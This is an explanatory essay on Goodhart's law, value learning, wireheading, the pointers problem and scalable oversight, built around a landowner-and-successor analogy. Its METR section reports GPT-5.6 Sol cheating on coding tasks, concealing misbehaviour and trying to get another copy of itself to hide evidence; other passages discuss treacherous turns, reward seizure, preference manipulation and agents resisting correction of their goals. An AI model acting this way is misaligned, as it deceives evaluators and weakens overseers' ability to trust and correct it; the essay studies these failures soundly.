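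Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish three forms of it by where the intervention happens:

- *Shared cause*: the agent changes something that affects both proxy and goal, as the streams do. This can work very well, but once all the plots are equally wet, the bird count no longer carries any information about their health.
- *Intermediary*: the agent changes a link between the goal and the proxy. If healthy plots have more insects and insects attract birds, releasing insects bred elsewhere adds birds and may do nothing for the plot.
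- *Metric manipulation*: the agent sets the proxy directly, like a teacher who raises her pupils' grades without teaching them anything.

They add that none of this requires the agent to misunderstand anything, whereas Manheim's *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* (2018) calls causal Goodhart "always a mistake of understanding". The first claim holds for the loss of the correlation between birds and health, which disappears when the successor restores the streams, however well it understands the soil. But the harm comes from relying on a correlation that one's own action has broken, and an agent that knew the causal diagram would not do that.

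### Knowing what would happen otherwise

To avoid the mistake, the successor needs to know how healthy a plot would be if it raised the bird count there. This is a *counterfactual*, a claim about what would happen under some action, whether or not anyone takes it. The successor cannot learn this from the landowner's records, because they would look the same if birds made the plain healthy by eating pests. Manheim's example is a policy of killing birds because they eat crops, which overlooks that the birds also eat pests.

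A trial with feeders on a few plots would help, but Manheim doubts that trials can establish the causes in a complicated system, because causes interact and one would have to test every combination. Ten causes, each present or absent, give 1,024 combinations. He also doubts that telling an AI to keep its side effects small would help much, since the AI would predict those effects from the same mistaken diagram. He expects such failures to appear when AI systems go into full use and not in earlier tests, where people choose the available actions and the causes are simple. MIRI's essay adds that even a correct theory of counterfactuals would not guarantee good choices, because the true diagram may not be among those the agent considers (a failure of realizability).

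An agent that delegates also needs counterfactuals about decisions its later self has not yet made. Suppose the later self thins the trees on a plot only when a soil survey shows that thinning will help. The thinned plots do better, so the present self might force its later self to thin every plot. That would damage the plots where a survey would have shown thinning to be harmful. The soil affects both the decision and the result, and forcing the decision removes the soil's influence on it, so thinning no longer goes with good results. To decide whether to trust its later self or bind it, the agent therefore has to compare what the later self would do if left alone with what would happen if the same action were imposed.

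### Agents that exploit the proxy

In *adversarial Goodhart*, another agent with its own goals makes the proxy fail. For example, basketball players who know that a coach selects by height can lie about their height. Manheim and Garrabrant call the party that relies on the proxy the *regulator*. They divide the cases by whether the regulator has given the other agent an incentive to raise the proxy.

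Without such an incentive, they call the problem *adversarial misalignment*. Their model of it doesn't require anyone to tamper with a measurement. They name it Campbell's law, after an older observation that people corrupt the indicators used to judge them. Suppose a contractor has many planting proposals, all worth 5 to the landowner, but she mistakenly rates half of them at 6 and half at 4. Half would also make the contractor a profit, regardless of her ratings. If he submitted everything, half of the proposals she rated at 6 would be profitable to him. But he knows how she rates proposals, so he submits only the profitable ones she will overrate and the unprofitable ones she will underrate. Half of his submissions would still earn him nothing, but every proposal she accepts is profitable to him.

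When the regulator does offer an incentive, the result can be a *cobra effect*. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that the British in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. In a *normal* cobra effect, the agent finds a cause of the proxy that the regulator had overlooked or taken as fixed, such as breeding, and changes it. In a *non-causal* cobra effect, the agent only selects more strongly for the proxy, as hunters would if they collected cobras from remote forests, where the snakes threatened nobody.

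Manheim later took a simpler view, writing in a comment under MIRI's essay that metrics fail in the same three ways whether or not other agents are involved. The contractor, for example, exploits noise in the landowner's ratings, and the breeders exploit a causal mistake. Manheim thinks other agents can make the problem much worse by adding the difficulties that game theory studies, such as failures to coordinate and competition for resources.

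In *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Manheim (2018) leaves adversaries out of the list of basic failures, then describes five ways several agents can cause those failures. Agents can fail to coordinate, exploit one another's metrics, feed each other false or filtered inputs, or take over each other's goals. They can also steer a system into failure by accident. For example, if a river can lose 100 units of water without harm and three farms each take 40, each farm stays within the limit, but the river dries up because they take 120 in total.

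Manheim is right about the mechanisms, but adversaries deserve separate treatment because they adapt to corrections. If the landowner corrects her ratings and the contractor finds out, he will change what he submits, whereas noise stays the same after she corrects for it.

### Manipulators that nobody put there

According to MIRI, an initial agent that builds its own successor can introduce an adversary unintentionally, because a search through a large and rich enough space will come across elements that behave strategically. If the elements are programs, some of them will model the test they are taking and do whatever passes it.

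Suppose that one candidate in a million is of this kind and always gets the top score. The chance that a search includes at least one is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ᴺ for N candidates. With 100 candidates it is 0.01%, with 10,000 it is 1%, and with ten million it is over 99.99%. The search then selects that candidate because of its score. A second, independent test would expose a candidate that had only been lucky, but a strategic candidate passes any test it recognises as a test. *Goodhart Taxonomy* describes the *treacherous turn* in these terms. An AI does what people want whenever it lacks the power to take over, so a perfect record during training doesn't show what it would do once it had that power.

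This argument shows that such elements exist and how quickly a harder search can find them, but not how common they are or whether a given training method favours them. The one-in-a-million figure above is made up. If strategic programs are much longer or slower than honest ones with the same scores, a search biased toward short, fast programs might rarely pick them.

Garrabrant's post offers little defence against adversaries. A regulator can keep the proxy secret, but Garrabrant expects this to fail against a superintelligent adversary. A regulator can also choose a proxy so simple, and optimise it so hard, that adversaries have no room to add anything. For example, a search for a good plan to reach Mars might return one that involves building a dangerous superintelligence, while a search for the fastest plan might exclude it because the detour takes time. Garrabrant warns that searching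 for the fastest plan is not a good approach either, since the rocket may accelerate too hard for its passengers to survive, which is an example of extremal Goodhart.

### The time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

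METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. It detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested on the same standard setup. In its intermediate submissions for one task, the model hid code that revealed the secret tests. In another task, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The result depends on how METR scores these attempts.

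| Cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Judging by other benchmarks and the long-term trend, it believes that the model is not far ahead of its rivals. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR states that it made no changes to its conclusions as a result.)

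The score is a proxy for the ability to do the work, and the model raised it by a route that bypasses that ability:

ability → score ← access to the hidden answers

*Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* treats tampering with this structure as causal Goodhart. For Manheim and Garrabrant, the classification also depends on who does the tampering. A teacher who alters grades commits causal Goodhart if she relies on the grades herself, but adversarial Goodhart if someone else relies on them. The model altered a score that METR relied on, so the case is adversarial Goodhart that works through a causal mechanism. It resembles the normal cobra effect, assuming that training rewarded the model for high scores. The model need not have had any aim concerning METR, and METR notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can also affect how often models cheat.

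METR also observed that the model sometimes concealed misbehaviour, and OpenAI's incident reports described the model trying to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR was still reassured that much of this behaviour was open, because this suggests that OpenAI would have noticed anything worse. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more. The number of detected incidents is a proxy that falls both when a model behaves better and when it hides its misbehaviour better.

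### Whether the kinds appear in order

According to MIRI's essay, the kinds of Goodhart should appear roughly in this order: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. Regressional Goodhart does come first, because it is present whenever anyone selects by an imperfect proxy. The order is also right for adversaries that come from the system's own search, as the calculation with ten million candidates illustrates. These adversaries have reason to wait until testing is over, which further delays evidence of them.

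Causal Goodhart fits the sequence less well, because its onset depends on whether the agent can act on the world rather than on how hard it optimizes. Adding even one bird feeder fails to improve a plot, while an agent that only chooses among existing plots can search as hard as it likes without meeting the problem. Manheim's reasons for expecting causal Goodhart at deployment suggest that it could come late. Adversarial Goodhart can also come early if adversaries are already present, as when a coach who has barely begun to select by height meets players who lie about it.

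So the order is a reasonable guess for a system that grows steadily more powerful and faces no outside opponents. But a developer should not take the absence of extremal failures as evidence that it is too early for adversarial ones.

### Whether there are four kinds

The essay refers to "(at least) four types", and leaves open whether wireheading is one of them, a fifth, or something separate. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that because some types are defined statistically and one in terms of agents, it is very hard to show that they are distinct and cover everything. The post also denies that regressional Goodhart belongs on the list. If taller players are better on average at every height, then selecting tall players does not make height a worse measure of skill among them.

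That last point is partly wrong. The measure does become less informative where selection is strongest. In the earlier example, where true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between score and true value is 0.71 across all candidates but only about 0.23 among those that score above 5. Even so, the average true value in that group is about 2.7, so the selection was worthwhile.

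*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this combination *benign*. It classifies cases by outcome instead of mechanism, building on *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024), which separated a *weak* law, where pushing the proxy further is useless, from a *strong* one, where it is harmful. As in the theorems of Kwa and colleagues, heavier tails are worse when the errors are independent of true value. But Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case in which large errors tend to accompany low true values, where true value falls towards its minimum faster when the tail is lighter. Their analysis does not yet include adversaries. A related workshop paper, *On the strength of goodhart's law* (Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi), classifies causal structures instead,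 including the shared cause.

The boundary between causal and extremal Goodhart is also blurred. *Constructing Goodhart* discusses the story of Soviet factories that were judged by the number of nails they made and so produced huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. The number of nails is a good guide to how many machines to buy, because machines affect the value of the output only through that number, but it is a bad guide to which mould to use, because the mould also affects the nails' size. This explanation is causal, but someone who only picked the existing factory that made the most nails might also end up with tiny ones, so by Garrabrant's test the failure is not causal Goodhart.

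The post also explains why such a proxy can work for a while. In an example from its comments, the goal is x + y, the proxy is x, and the factory's limits are x² + y² ≤ 2. From x = y = 0, raising x increases the goal without reducing y. The goal reaches its maximum of 2 at x = y = 1, and beyond that point any increase in x forces y down by more than x rises. At the largest possible x, about 1.41, y is 0 and the goal has dropped to about 1.41.

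In *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, Mateusz proposes replacing the four kinds of Goodhart with three kinds of error about a causal diagram. An agent can be wrong about which things affect which (structure), about the size of those effects (function), or about the element of chance (randomness). Under this scheme, causal Goodhart is an error of structure and extremal Goodhart is an error of function. In adversarial Goodhart, the world changes after the agent learns the diagram but before it acts.

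This is tidier and describes all the errors in the same terms. But an adversary is an unusual kind of change in the world, because what it does depends on which proxy the agent chose. Even if the landowner learned an accurate new diagram of the contractor's behaviour, it would go out of date as soon as she used it. Manheim's version reflects this dependence by describing three basic failures and explaining separately how agents exploit them.

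### A later self as an adversary

A self-improving AI's successor starts out sharing the AI's goals, so a contractor is a poor model for that successor. Causal Goodhart is the more immediate danger. The AI may be able to change its own tests and records as easily as its own code, and weakening a test raises its score just as a real improvement does. Adversarial Goodhart arises if the AI looks for improvements by searching through many versions of itself, because the winning version may have won by being good at passing tests.

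Searching among candidate successors is riskier when an AI builds a new system, because the candidates do not start with its goals and tests before the handover may not expose one that behaves strategically to pass them.

People who delegate to AI face both dangers at once. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol showed considerable awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment, so delegators cannot count on keeping their proxies secret. Even a well-meaning successor that understands causes better than they do can fail them. In a reply under his post, Manheim imagines someone who asks an AI for a glass of water without knowing that heavy water exists. The AI knows that water comes in two forms and supplies equal amounts of each, and the harm does not show for months. If the person were relying on their own later self instead, that self would at least start out with the same idea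 of water.

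## Telling a successor what to value

A successor that knows more about water than the person it serves still has to work out what she meant by "water". MIRI's essay describes this problem from the successor's side, comparing it to an adult trying to help a toddler. The landowner is in the toddler's position. Suppose she tells her successor that she wants the plain as it was before people came. The successor knows that people have burned and grazed this land ever since the glaciers melted, so before people came, the plain was covered in ice.

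Her choices are also inconsistent. On Monday she prefers more deer to more saplings, on Tuesday more saplings to more songbirds, and on Wednesday more songbirds to more deer. No utility function can represent all three preferences. She can't easily correct the successor when it guesses wrong, because a successor capable enough to be useful is also hard for her to supervise.

### Learning her wishes by working with her

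*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers what a person wants from what she does, assuming that she pursues her goals well. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that using this method to give machines their goals has two flaws. A robot that watches a person make coffee and adopts her goal will want coffee for itself. And a person who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because she never shows the robot where she keeps the spare beans.

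Their alternative, CIRL, is a game with two players, a human and a robot. At each step both see the state of the world s and choose actions a_H and a_R, and both receive the same reward:

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ).

The parameter θ represents what the human wants. She knows θ from the start, while the robot has only a prior probability for each possible value. Because they share the same reward, the robot has a reason to learn θ, and she has a reason to help it do so.

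Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with paper clips and staples, but the same example works with trees. Suppose an oak is worth θ to a landowner and a birch is worth 1 − θ. She plants two trees while the robot watches, and then it plants either 50 of each kind or 90 of one kind. If θ is 0.49, two birches are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1. But a robot that sees two birches, and assumes she planted what she likes best, can conclude only that θ is below 0.5. It will plant 90 birches, worth 45.9. If she plants one of each, it will plant 50 of each, worth 50, so she loses 0.02 on her own trees and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

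The researchers also simulated people steering a robot around a grid, using 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences. The robot learned more from paths chosen to teach it than from paths chosen only to collect reward. It did best when it expected the human to be somewhat unreliable. When it expected perfection, it could not tell many possible preferences apart, and when it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing.

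The landowner, like the toddler, breaks several assumptions of the game:

- *There is one θ, and it never changes.* No θ fits her choices about deer, saplings and songbirds. A robot that treats them as noisy signs of a fixed θ will find that equal values fit best, and conclude that she hardly minds which she gets. She may care intensely about all three.
- *She knows θ.* She learns what she wants partly by seeing the results.
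- *Both players describe the world in the same terms.* The state she has asked for does not appear in the successor's description of the plain.
- *She acts on a sensible plan, which the robot can interpret.* The best pair of policies even assumes that the two could coordinate before the game began.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) relaxes the assumption that the human is rational. The method relies on her having full information to do this, so it helps with a landowner who makes mistakes but not with one who doesn't know her own θ.

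Even an ideal pupil can find that several goals explain the same behaviour. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) calls this the underdetermination problem, and proposes inferring some of a person's values from her other values as well as from her behaviour. If the landowner wants clean streams because she loves otters, the successor can guess that she would object to otter traps, although it has never seen her near one. The guess depends on her values being coherent, which is only partly true.

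### Seizing the signal

The landowner could instead rate the plain every evening, from 0 to 10, and tell the successor to earn high ratings. This is ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a reward signal takes the place of a written goal. A capable successor may find that the surest way to get a 10 is to take over the phone she uses to send the ratings. An agent is *wireheading* when it seizes control of its reward signal instead of doing what the signal was meant to reward.

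Guarding the source of reward does not remove an agent's motive to seize it. MIRI's essay describes a sealed box that holds the source of reward, perhaps along with an intelligent system that works out what people would want to reward and punishes attempts to tamper with the box. An agent that understands this arrangement still gets the most reward by capturing the box.

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, changes what the agent maximises. Let h be a complete history of what the agent does and observes. A reinforcement learner chooses the action a with the highest

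Σ P(h | a) × (total reward received in h),

while an *observation-utility agent* replaces the total reward with its own utility function:

Σ P(h | a) × U(h).

The second agent evaluates each possible future by its current utility function, U, not by the rating it will receive or the utility function it will have after altering U. A plan to capture the phone leads to a future in which the plain is neglected, and that future scores badly under U.

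The table compares three plans. In the last of them, the successor persuades the landowner to love gravel and then gravels the plain.

| Plan | Rating it will receive | Value by its present estimate of her wishes | Value by whatever she will want afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the plain | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Take over the phone | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Persuade her to love gravel | 10 | 2 | 10 |

A reinforcement learner has an incentive to choose either of the bad plans. An observation-utility agent with a good estimate of her wishes restores the plain. If the successor's utility function is "whatever she wants", it can succeed by changing what she wants, which is the failure shown in the right-hand column.

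### A utility function it has to learn

Dewey's proposal leaves open where U comes from. He suggests a *value learner*, which keeps a range of possible utility functions and weighs them by the evidence:

Σ P(h | a) × Σ P(U | h) × U(h).

*Value learners & wireheading* explains the rule with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich to someone's home or workplace. In the landowner's case, suppose the successor thinks she is equally likely to want woodland or meadow. The right choice is worth 10 and the wrong one nothing, so guessing is worth 5 on average. If a conversation with her settles the matter but reduces the value by 1, asking first is worth 9. The successor asks because the answer is useful, so it needs no separate reward for asking.

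But somebody has to tell the successor what counts as evidence about U, which means telling it who the landowner is. If it recognises her imperfectly by camera, it may count a life-size photograph of her smiling as her approval. The successor could then fill the barn with photographs, which is again wireheading, this time through the evidence about U.

A successor that correctly identifies whose preferences to satisfy may still manipulate those preferences. In Dewey's rule, the weights P(U | h) depend on the history, which the successor's own actions affect. MIRI's essay gives the extreme case of a drug that makes people care only about taking the drug. An agent that has correctly learned to value satisfying human preferences might hand it out, because those new preferences are so easy to satisfy.

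Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, traces this to a difference between learning facts and learning values. An agent that is learning values already has some, and these affect which lessons it would like to receive. He finds that the problem can be fully solved for agents that use probabilities over utility functions, though he acknowledges that this may be too restrictive.

A natural requirement on such an agent is that no action should change, on average, what it expects to conclude about her wishes:

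Σ P(h | a) × P(U | h) = P(U), for every action a.

This has the same form as the weighted average behind the reflection principle. It rules out the gravel plan, which would move the probability that she wants gravel from almost 0 to almost 1. But it isn't sufficient by itself, because the successor could toss a coin and persuade her to want woodland on heads and meadow on tails. The average probability of each stays at one half, and if persuading her carries no penalty, this is worth 10, while asking her honestly is worth 9. Ruling this out requires the successor to count as evidence only what she would have wanted without its influence.

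That is a counterfactual question, and it may have no definite answer for someone like the landowner. Asking whether she wants woodland "like her grandmother's" or "like a plantation" already biases her answer. The toddler's answers are even easier to influence.

### Feedback from somewhere else

Another remedy is to change where the feedback comes from. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Tom Everitt and colleagues study agents whose observed reward may differ from the true reward in some states. This corruption includes bugs, bad sensors, misread instructions and wireheading. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it full reward.

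Without further assumptions, the robot cannot tell which rewards are real. For any true reward and any pattern of corruption, there is an opposite pair that swaps the good and bad states but produces exactly the same observations. The reward for the shower might be a fault, or people might want the shower and the reward for baking cakes might be the fault.

Keeping corruption rare helps surprisingly little, and so does having the robot treat rewards only as evidence of the true reward. Everitt and colleagues construct a case where at most two states are corrupt and the robot can reach every state and stay there. If there are 100 states in total, a robot that maximises expected true reward can still lose 0.99 of a possible 1 at every step in the long run, because it settles on the state whose reward looks best and cannot find out that this state is corrupt.

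Now the landowner's robot can be in one of two places, the meadow or the shed, each with a true reward of 0 or 1. The robot knows that at most one of the two places distorts the feedback it receives there.

| Type of feedback | Heard in the meadow | Heard in the shed | True rewards still possible (meadow, shed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each place reports on itself | Meadow 0 | Shed 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
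| Each place reports on both | Meadow 0, shed 1 | Meadow 0, shed 1 | (0, 1) |

With reports of the first type, either the shed's 1 or the meadow's 0 could be a distortion. With the second type, any answer except (0, 1) would mean that both places distort, and the robot knows that they don't both distort. The paper calls the second type *decoupled* feedback because the robot learns about a place without having to be there.

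This example is easy because the reports agree. If the robot heard in the shed that the shed was worth 1 and in the meadow that it was worth 0, it would know that one report was wrong but not which. A report from a third place, such as the landowner's kitchen, would settle the matter by majority. In general, when at most q places distort reports, the robot can learn every true reward if it can get from any place to any other and hears about each place either from somewhere known to be safe or from more than 2q places.

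Everitt and colleagues use this result to compare ways of teaching values. Stories can meet the condition because they can describe any situation and reach the agent almost anywhere. Careful evaluations can also meet it, because people can give them in a laboratory they have made safe. CIRL often cannot, because a person's action mainly shows how she ranks the situations she can reach from where she is. Suppose the robot in the shed always misreads the landowner's wave for "come out" as "stay". It would see the same thing if its camera worked and she wanted it in the shed, so it cannot tell from the wave whether the camera is faulty. If it thinks faults are unlikely and learns nothing about the shed from elsewhere, it will stay there for good.

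The theorem depends on errors being specific to particular places. If the landowner wrongly believes that lime improves the soil, she'll say so in the meadow, the kitchen and the shed, so taking the majority of her answers won't correct the mistake. The paper suggests that irrational humans and mistaken evaluations need different assumptions.

### Stable pointers to value

According to MIRI's essay, anything marked as the true repository of value tends to get hacked, whether it is a button, a box or a person. The essay therefore calls for a *stable pointer*, an indirect reference to what the initial agent values that gives the successor no reason to tamper with the thing it refers to. "Do what the landowner wants" is a pointer because it refers to the landowner's wants without listing them. It is not yet stable because, as the gravel example shows, those wants can be changed by persuasion.

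Demski developed the idea in a series of posts. The second, *Stable Pointers to Value II*, sorts the approaches into three groups. Standard reinforcement learners predict their reward and so have an incentive to hack whatever supplies it. Demski calls this the easy problem of wireheading, and observation-utility agents solve it. But an agent that is uncertain about its utility function, and plans to learn more, may acquire a new incentive to manipulate the people it learns from, which Demski regards as the hard problem.

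His remaining group is *approval-directed* agents, which choose each action by how much a human would approve of it and make no plans of their own beyond it. Such a successor would not act on Monday to make approval easier to get on Friday. However, the landowner's judgement would limit every step. She would approve of the lime, but she would have to assess a drainage scheme herself, and she delegated because she couldn't do that.

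A third post tries to avoid relying on any final authority. It uses quantilizers, which pick at random among the better options instead of taking the best, to choose the learning system itself. One system proposes a safe range of question-answering systems, another proposes a way to score them, and the process picks from near the top and repeats. The hope is that this settles into a stable state without any single judgement having to be right at the start.

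*Recursive Quantilizers II* sets out what such a system would have to do and acknowledges that the earlier design fell short. People should be able to give feedback on how the system reaches its answers, and that feedback should apply to every part that adapts. The system should also be able to reinterpret what it has been told, which the earlier design had no method for. If the landowner later discovers what lime does to the soil, she will want the successor to treat her old instructions as attempts to say "make the soil healthy".

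### When her wish refers to nothing the successor knows

In wireheading, a successor interferes with the source of its instructions. John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, raised a problem in 2020 that would remain even if the successor never did this. His essay *The Pointers Problem* describes an AI that learns what someone wants by showing him pictures of possible worlds and asking him to rank the worlds. One of them has a genocide under way in a distant country, but the pictures don't show it. He therefore ranks that world about as high as one without the genocide, although he would much prefer the one without.

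The landowner has the same trouble with photographs of her plain. Two restoration schemes look equally green in them, but one has poisoned the groundwater, which she cares about and cannot see.

Let X be what she sees and Z the things she cares about, such as clean water, contented animals and an unspoiled landscape. Z consists of *latent variables*, parts of her picture of the world that she infers and never observes directly. There are two things the successor might maximise:

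- her estimate, E_her[u(Z) | X], which is how good she would judge the plain to be from what she sees
- u(Z) itself, which is how good the plain is.

Maximising her estimate is the obvious mistake, because the successor can raise it as much by hiding a problem as by solving it. The result is a plain that looks beautiful in photographs. *The pointers problem distilled*, a shorter restatement of Wentworth's argument, warns that such an AI would accept any suffering that people cannot see. Demski's follow-up, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, adds that even a perfect model of human judgement would not help. Searching for options that the model rates highly turns up *siren worlds*, which look wonderful to people but may not be good for them.

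So the successor should aim at u(Z), but Z is defined in the landowner's model, and the successor has a different and better one. "Clean groundwater" probably has an equivalent in the successor's model, since the successor also has a concept of groundwater and can measure what is in it. But "the plain as it was before people came" has no single equivalent. The successor could remove every visible trace of people, recreate the tundra that the first hunters found, or copy the painting in the landowner's hall that gave her the idea. Each fits part of what she said, and the facts about the plain do not determine which is right.

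Wentworth also points out that people never work out many of the variables they care about. A person may have no opinion about whether beetles can suffer until somebody asks, and even then their observations may not settle the question.

This differs from an ordinary shortage of information. With a camera that could see underground, the landowner would rank the two schemes correctly, but no camera would show her the plain before people. Treating her preferences as incomplete, so that she ranks only some outcomes, does not help either, because the outcomes she does rank are still outcomes in her own model. Designers could set a general rule for translating concepts, but people may differ over how they would want their own mistaken concepts repaired. One landowner, told about the ice, would settle for fewer fences, while another would feel that the project had lost its point.

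### Concepts that two minds would share

The most hopeful reply is that any good model of the world will contain structure corresponding to much of what people care about. Wentworth discusses this *natural abstraction hypothesis* in the AXRP podcast episode *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). Usually, only a small summary of the information about one part of the world matters far away from it. If so, different minds should arrive at much the same summaries, and people's everyday concepts are among them.

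Wentworth and David Lorell later made the idea more exact with *natural latents*. A variable is a natural latent of a group of things if it meets two conditions, at least approximately:

- Once you know the variable, the things tell you nothing further about one another.
- You can work the variable out from the group even if any one of the things is missing.

The species of a stand of oaks comes close to meeting these conditions. If you know what oaks are like, examining one tree teaches you little about the next, and you can still identify the species if any one tree is left out. If two agents make the same predictions about the trees, and each has a variable that meets the conditions, either agent's variable determines the other's, up to a small error. The landowner's "oak" would then refer to something in the successor's model, whatever the successor calls it.

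"Unspoiled" does much worse, because it depends on a history that the plain never had, and no set of facts about the plots determines it. The argument for oaks also has a gap, because it compares agents that make the same predictions, and a more capable successor is useful partly because its predictions differ. For example, it may have found that what she calls one species is two.

Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation* (2025) treats concepts as a way of storing information. Ordinary compression makes a file as short as possible, but a reader may have to unpack all of it to answer one question. Eisenstat asks how to arrange the contents so that someone interested in only a few variables needs to look up only the information relevant to those variables. He shows that any two sufficiently efficient arrangements of the same material must contain roughly corresponding pieces. The pieces serve as concepts,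 and the correspondence would allow one agent to find another's concepts in its own model.

Demski has written that most of his hope in this area comes from Eisenstat's theory. He would like to define notions such as agency, alignment and corrigibility in a framework that handles changes in concepts from the start. So far, the theory's theorems are about agents that model the same variables, as the landowner and her successor do with trees and rainfall. Nobody has shown that what people value most is among the pieces that efficient arrangements share.

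### Reward models as pointers

Developers already use reward models as pointers of this kind, to refer indirectly to what people want. The reference can be loose, as it was for the reward model that had come to reward apologies, which good answers in the training data happened to contain.

Two problems are easy to confuse here. A successor may lack the concept that the initial agent has in mind, as with the plain before people. Or it may have the concept, but the feedback may reinforce something else that is correlated with it. The AI that hoarded keys in the experiment Salib describes is an example of the second problem, since a chest is not a difficult concept. Natural latents might solve only the first problem.

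Feedback is especially poor at showing whether a person wants something for its own sake or as a means to something else. If the landowner keeps choosing schemes with beehives, she may love bees or she may only want her orchard pollinated. Both explanations fit her choices until the successor finds that drones could pollinate the orchard more cheaply. Common reward-learning methods do not separate ends from means, so they can get this wrong even after many comparisons. It would help to ask her whether she would still want the hives if the orchard no longer needed them, but the successor must first suspect the ambiguity.

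### An AI that passes on its own goal

The AI in the earlier example, with its short piece of code that counts trees, avoids most of this. It copies U, and the successor judges plans by U as an observation-utility agent would. The AI therefore doesn't have to infer its goal from behaviour, find itself with a camera or worry that its successor will persuade it to value something else. It still faces the risk of an ontological crisis, the one remaining part of the pointers problem, if the successor classifies plants differently.

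Even there, the AI is better placed than the landowner because it can hand over its entire model of the world along with U, and she can't. The successor can then look up what "tree" meant to its predecessor, including the borderline cases. If the AI's model contains a mistake as basic as the landowner's idea of the plain before people, though, the successor can learn exactly what the AI believed but not what it would have wanted instead.

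The AI's advantage shrinks if its goal U is itself a pointer, such as "whatever the landowner wants". The AI can easily copy this goal, but the copy is as vulnerable as the original to a successor that would rather change what she wants than provide it. If the goal is spread through billions of trained parameters, the AI can't copy it separately and must rely on description and inference, as the landowner does.

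Observation-utility agents also judge a new utility function the way they judge a captured phone, by using their current utility function to score the future that would result. This suits an AI trying to preserve its goal better than it suits the landowner. If U wrongly counts plantation pines as woodland, the successor will predict fewer trees after she corrects U, and will treat that as a reason not to let her correct it.

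## Weak supervisors and strong models in machine learning

The landowner cannot assess a drainage scheme, so her ratings alone will not teach a successor to design good ones. Machine-learning researchers study this problem under the name *scalable oversight*, and look for ways that weaker supervisors can judge or train systems whose work they cannot fully check. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a very simple method: they let people chat with an unreliable AI assistant while working on hard tasks. These people did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than they did without it.

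In this research, the weak supervisor is the initial agent and the strong model is the successor. Researchers replace trust with something they can measure, such as how often the supervisor picks the right answer, or how well a model performs after training on the supervisor's judgements. They can do this because they choose questions whose answers they know and keep those answers from the supervisor.

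### Amplification

*Iterated amplification* is a way to make the initial agent itself more capable, which MIRI's essay considers as an alternative to building a successor. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe a human H who answers questions with the help of several copies of an AI system X, which then learns from the results. Four processes run side by side:

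1. H takes a question, puts a fixed number of subquestions to copies of X, and combines their replies into an answer.
2. A second model, H′, learns to imitate how H chooses subquestions and combines replies.
3. H′ takes over from H and answers many more questions with the help of X.
4. X learns to give those answers directly, without subquestions.

X starts by answering at random, so at first H gets no help and can answer only easy questions. Once X has learned those answers, H can use them to answer slightly harder questions, which X learns in turn. If this keeps working, X comes to approximate a large team of copies of H, arranged as a tree. A tree with three subquestions per question and ten levels below the top would have 88,573 members. Nobody has to assemble this team, because each round of training splits questions only once.

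The landowner would not have to write down her goal, since it would be implicit in how she combines the replies. She would still have to recognise a good answer once she had all the parts.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy tasks. In one, X is given a reshuffling of the numbers 1 to 64 and must work out where a number ends up after up to 64 rounds of it. One can find where 5 lands after 64 rounds by finding where it lands after 32, and then where that number lands after 32 more. X learned such tasks almost as fast as a system trained on the right answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas the other system needed tens of millions of right answers. However, a hand-written program took the place of H, so the experiments do not show whether people can split up real problems.

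MIRI objects that the initial agent must also know how to split problems without starting harmful subcomputations. An agent with thousands of helpers could easily tell them to try every possible drainage scheme and report the one that scores best on some test. Goodhart's law then applies again inside the tree, even though every helper did as it was told.

### Debate

In amplification, an independent copy of X answers each subquestion. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, propose that two AI systems instead argue against each other in a zero-sum game. They take turns making short statements, and a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.

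Suppose one system recommends a drainage scheme and the other objects that it assumes too little rain in March. The first system cites its source, and its opponent replies that the source covers a different valley. The landowner can check that on a map, although she could never have checked the scheme itself. This kind of debate follows a single path down the tree, because an opponent trying to win has a reason to attack the weakest claim. With ten levels, that means ten steps instead of 88,573 answers.

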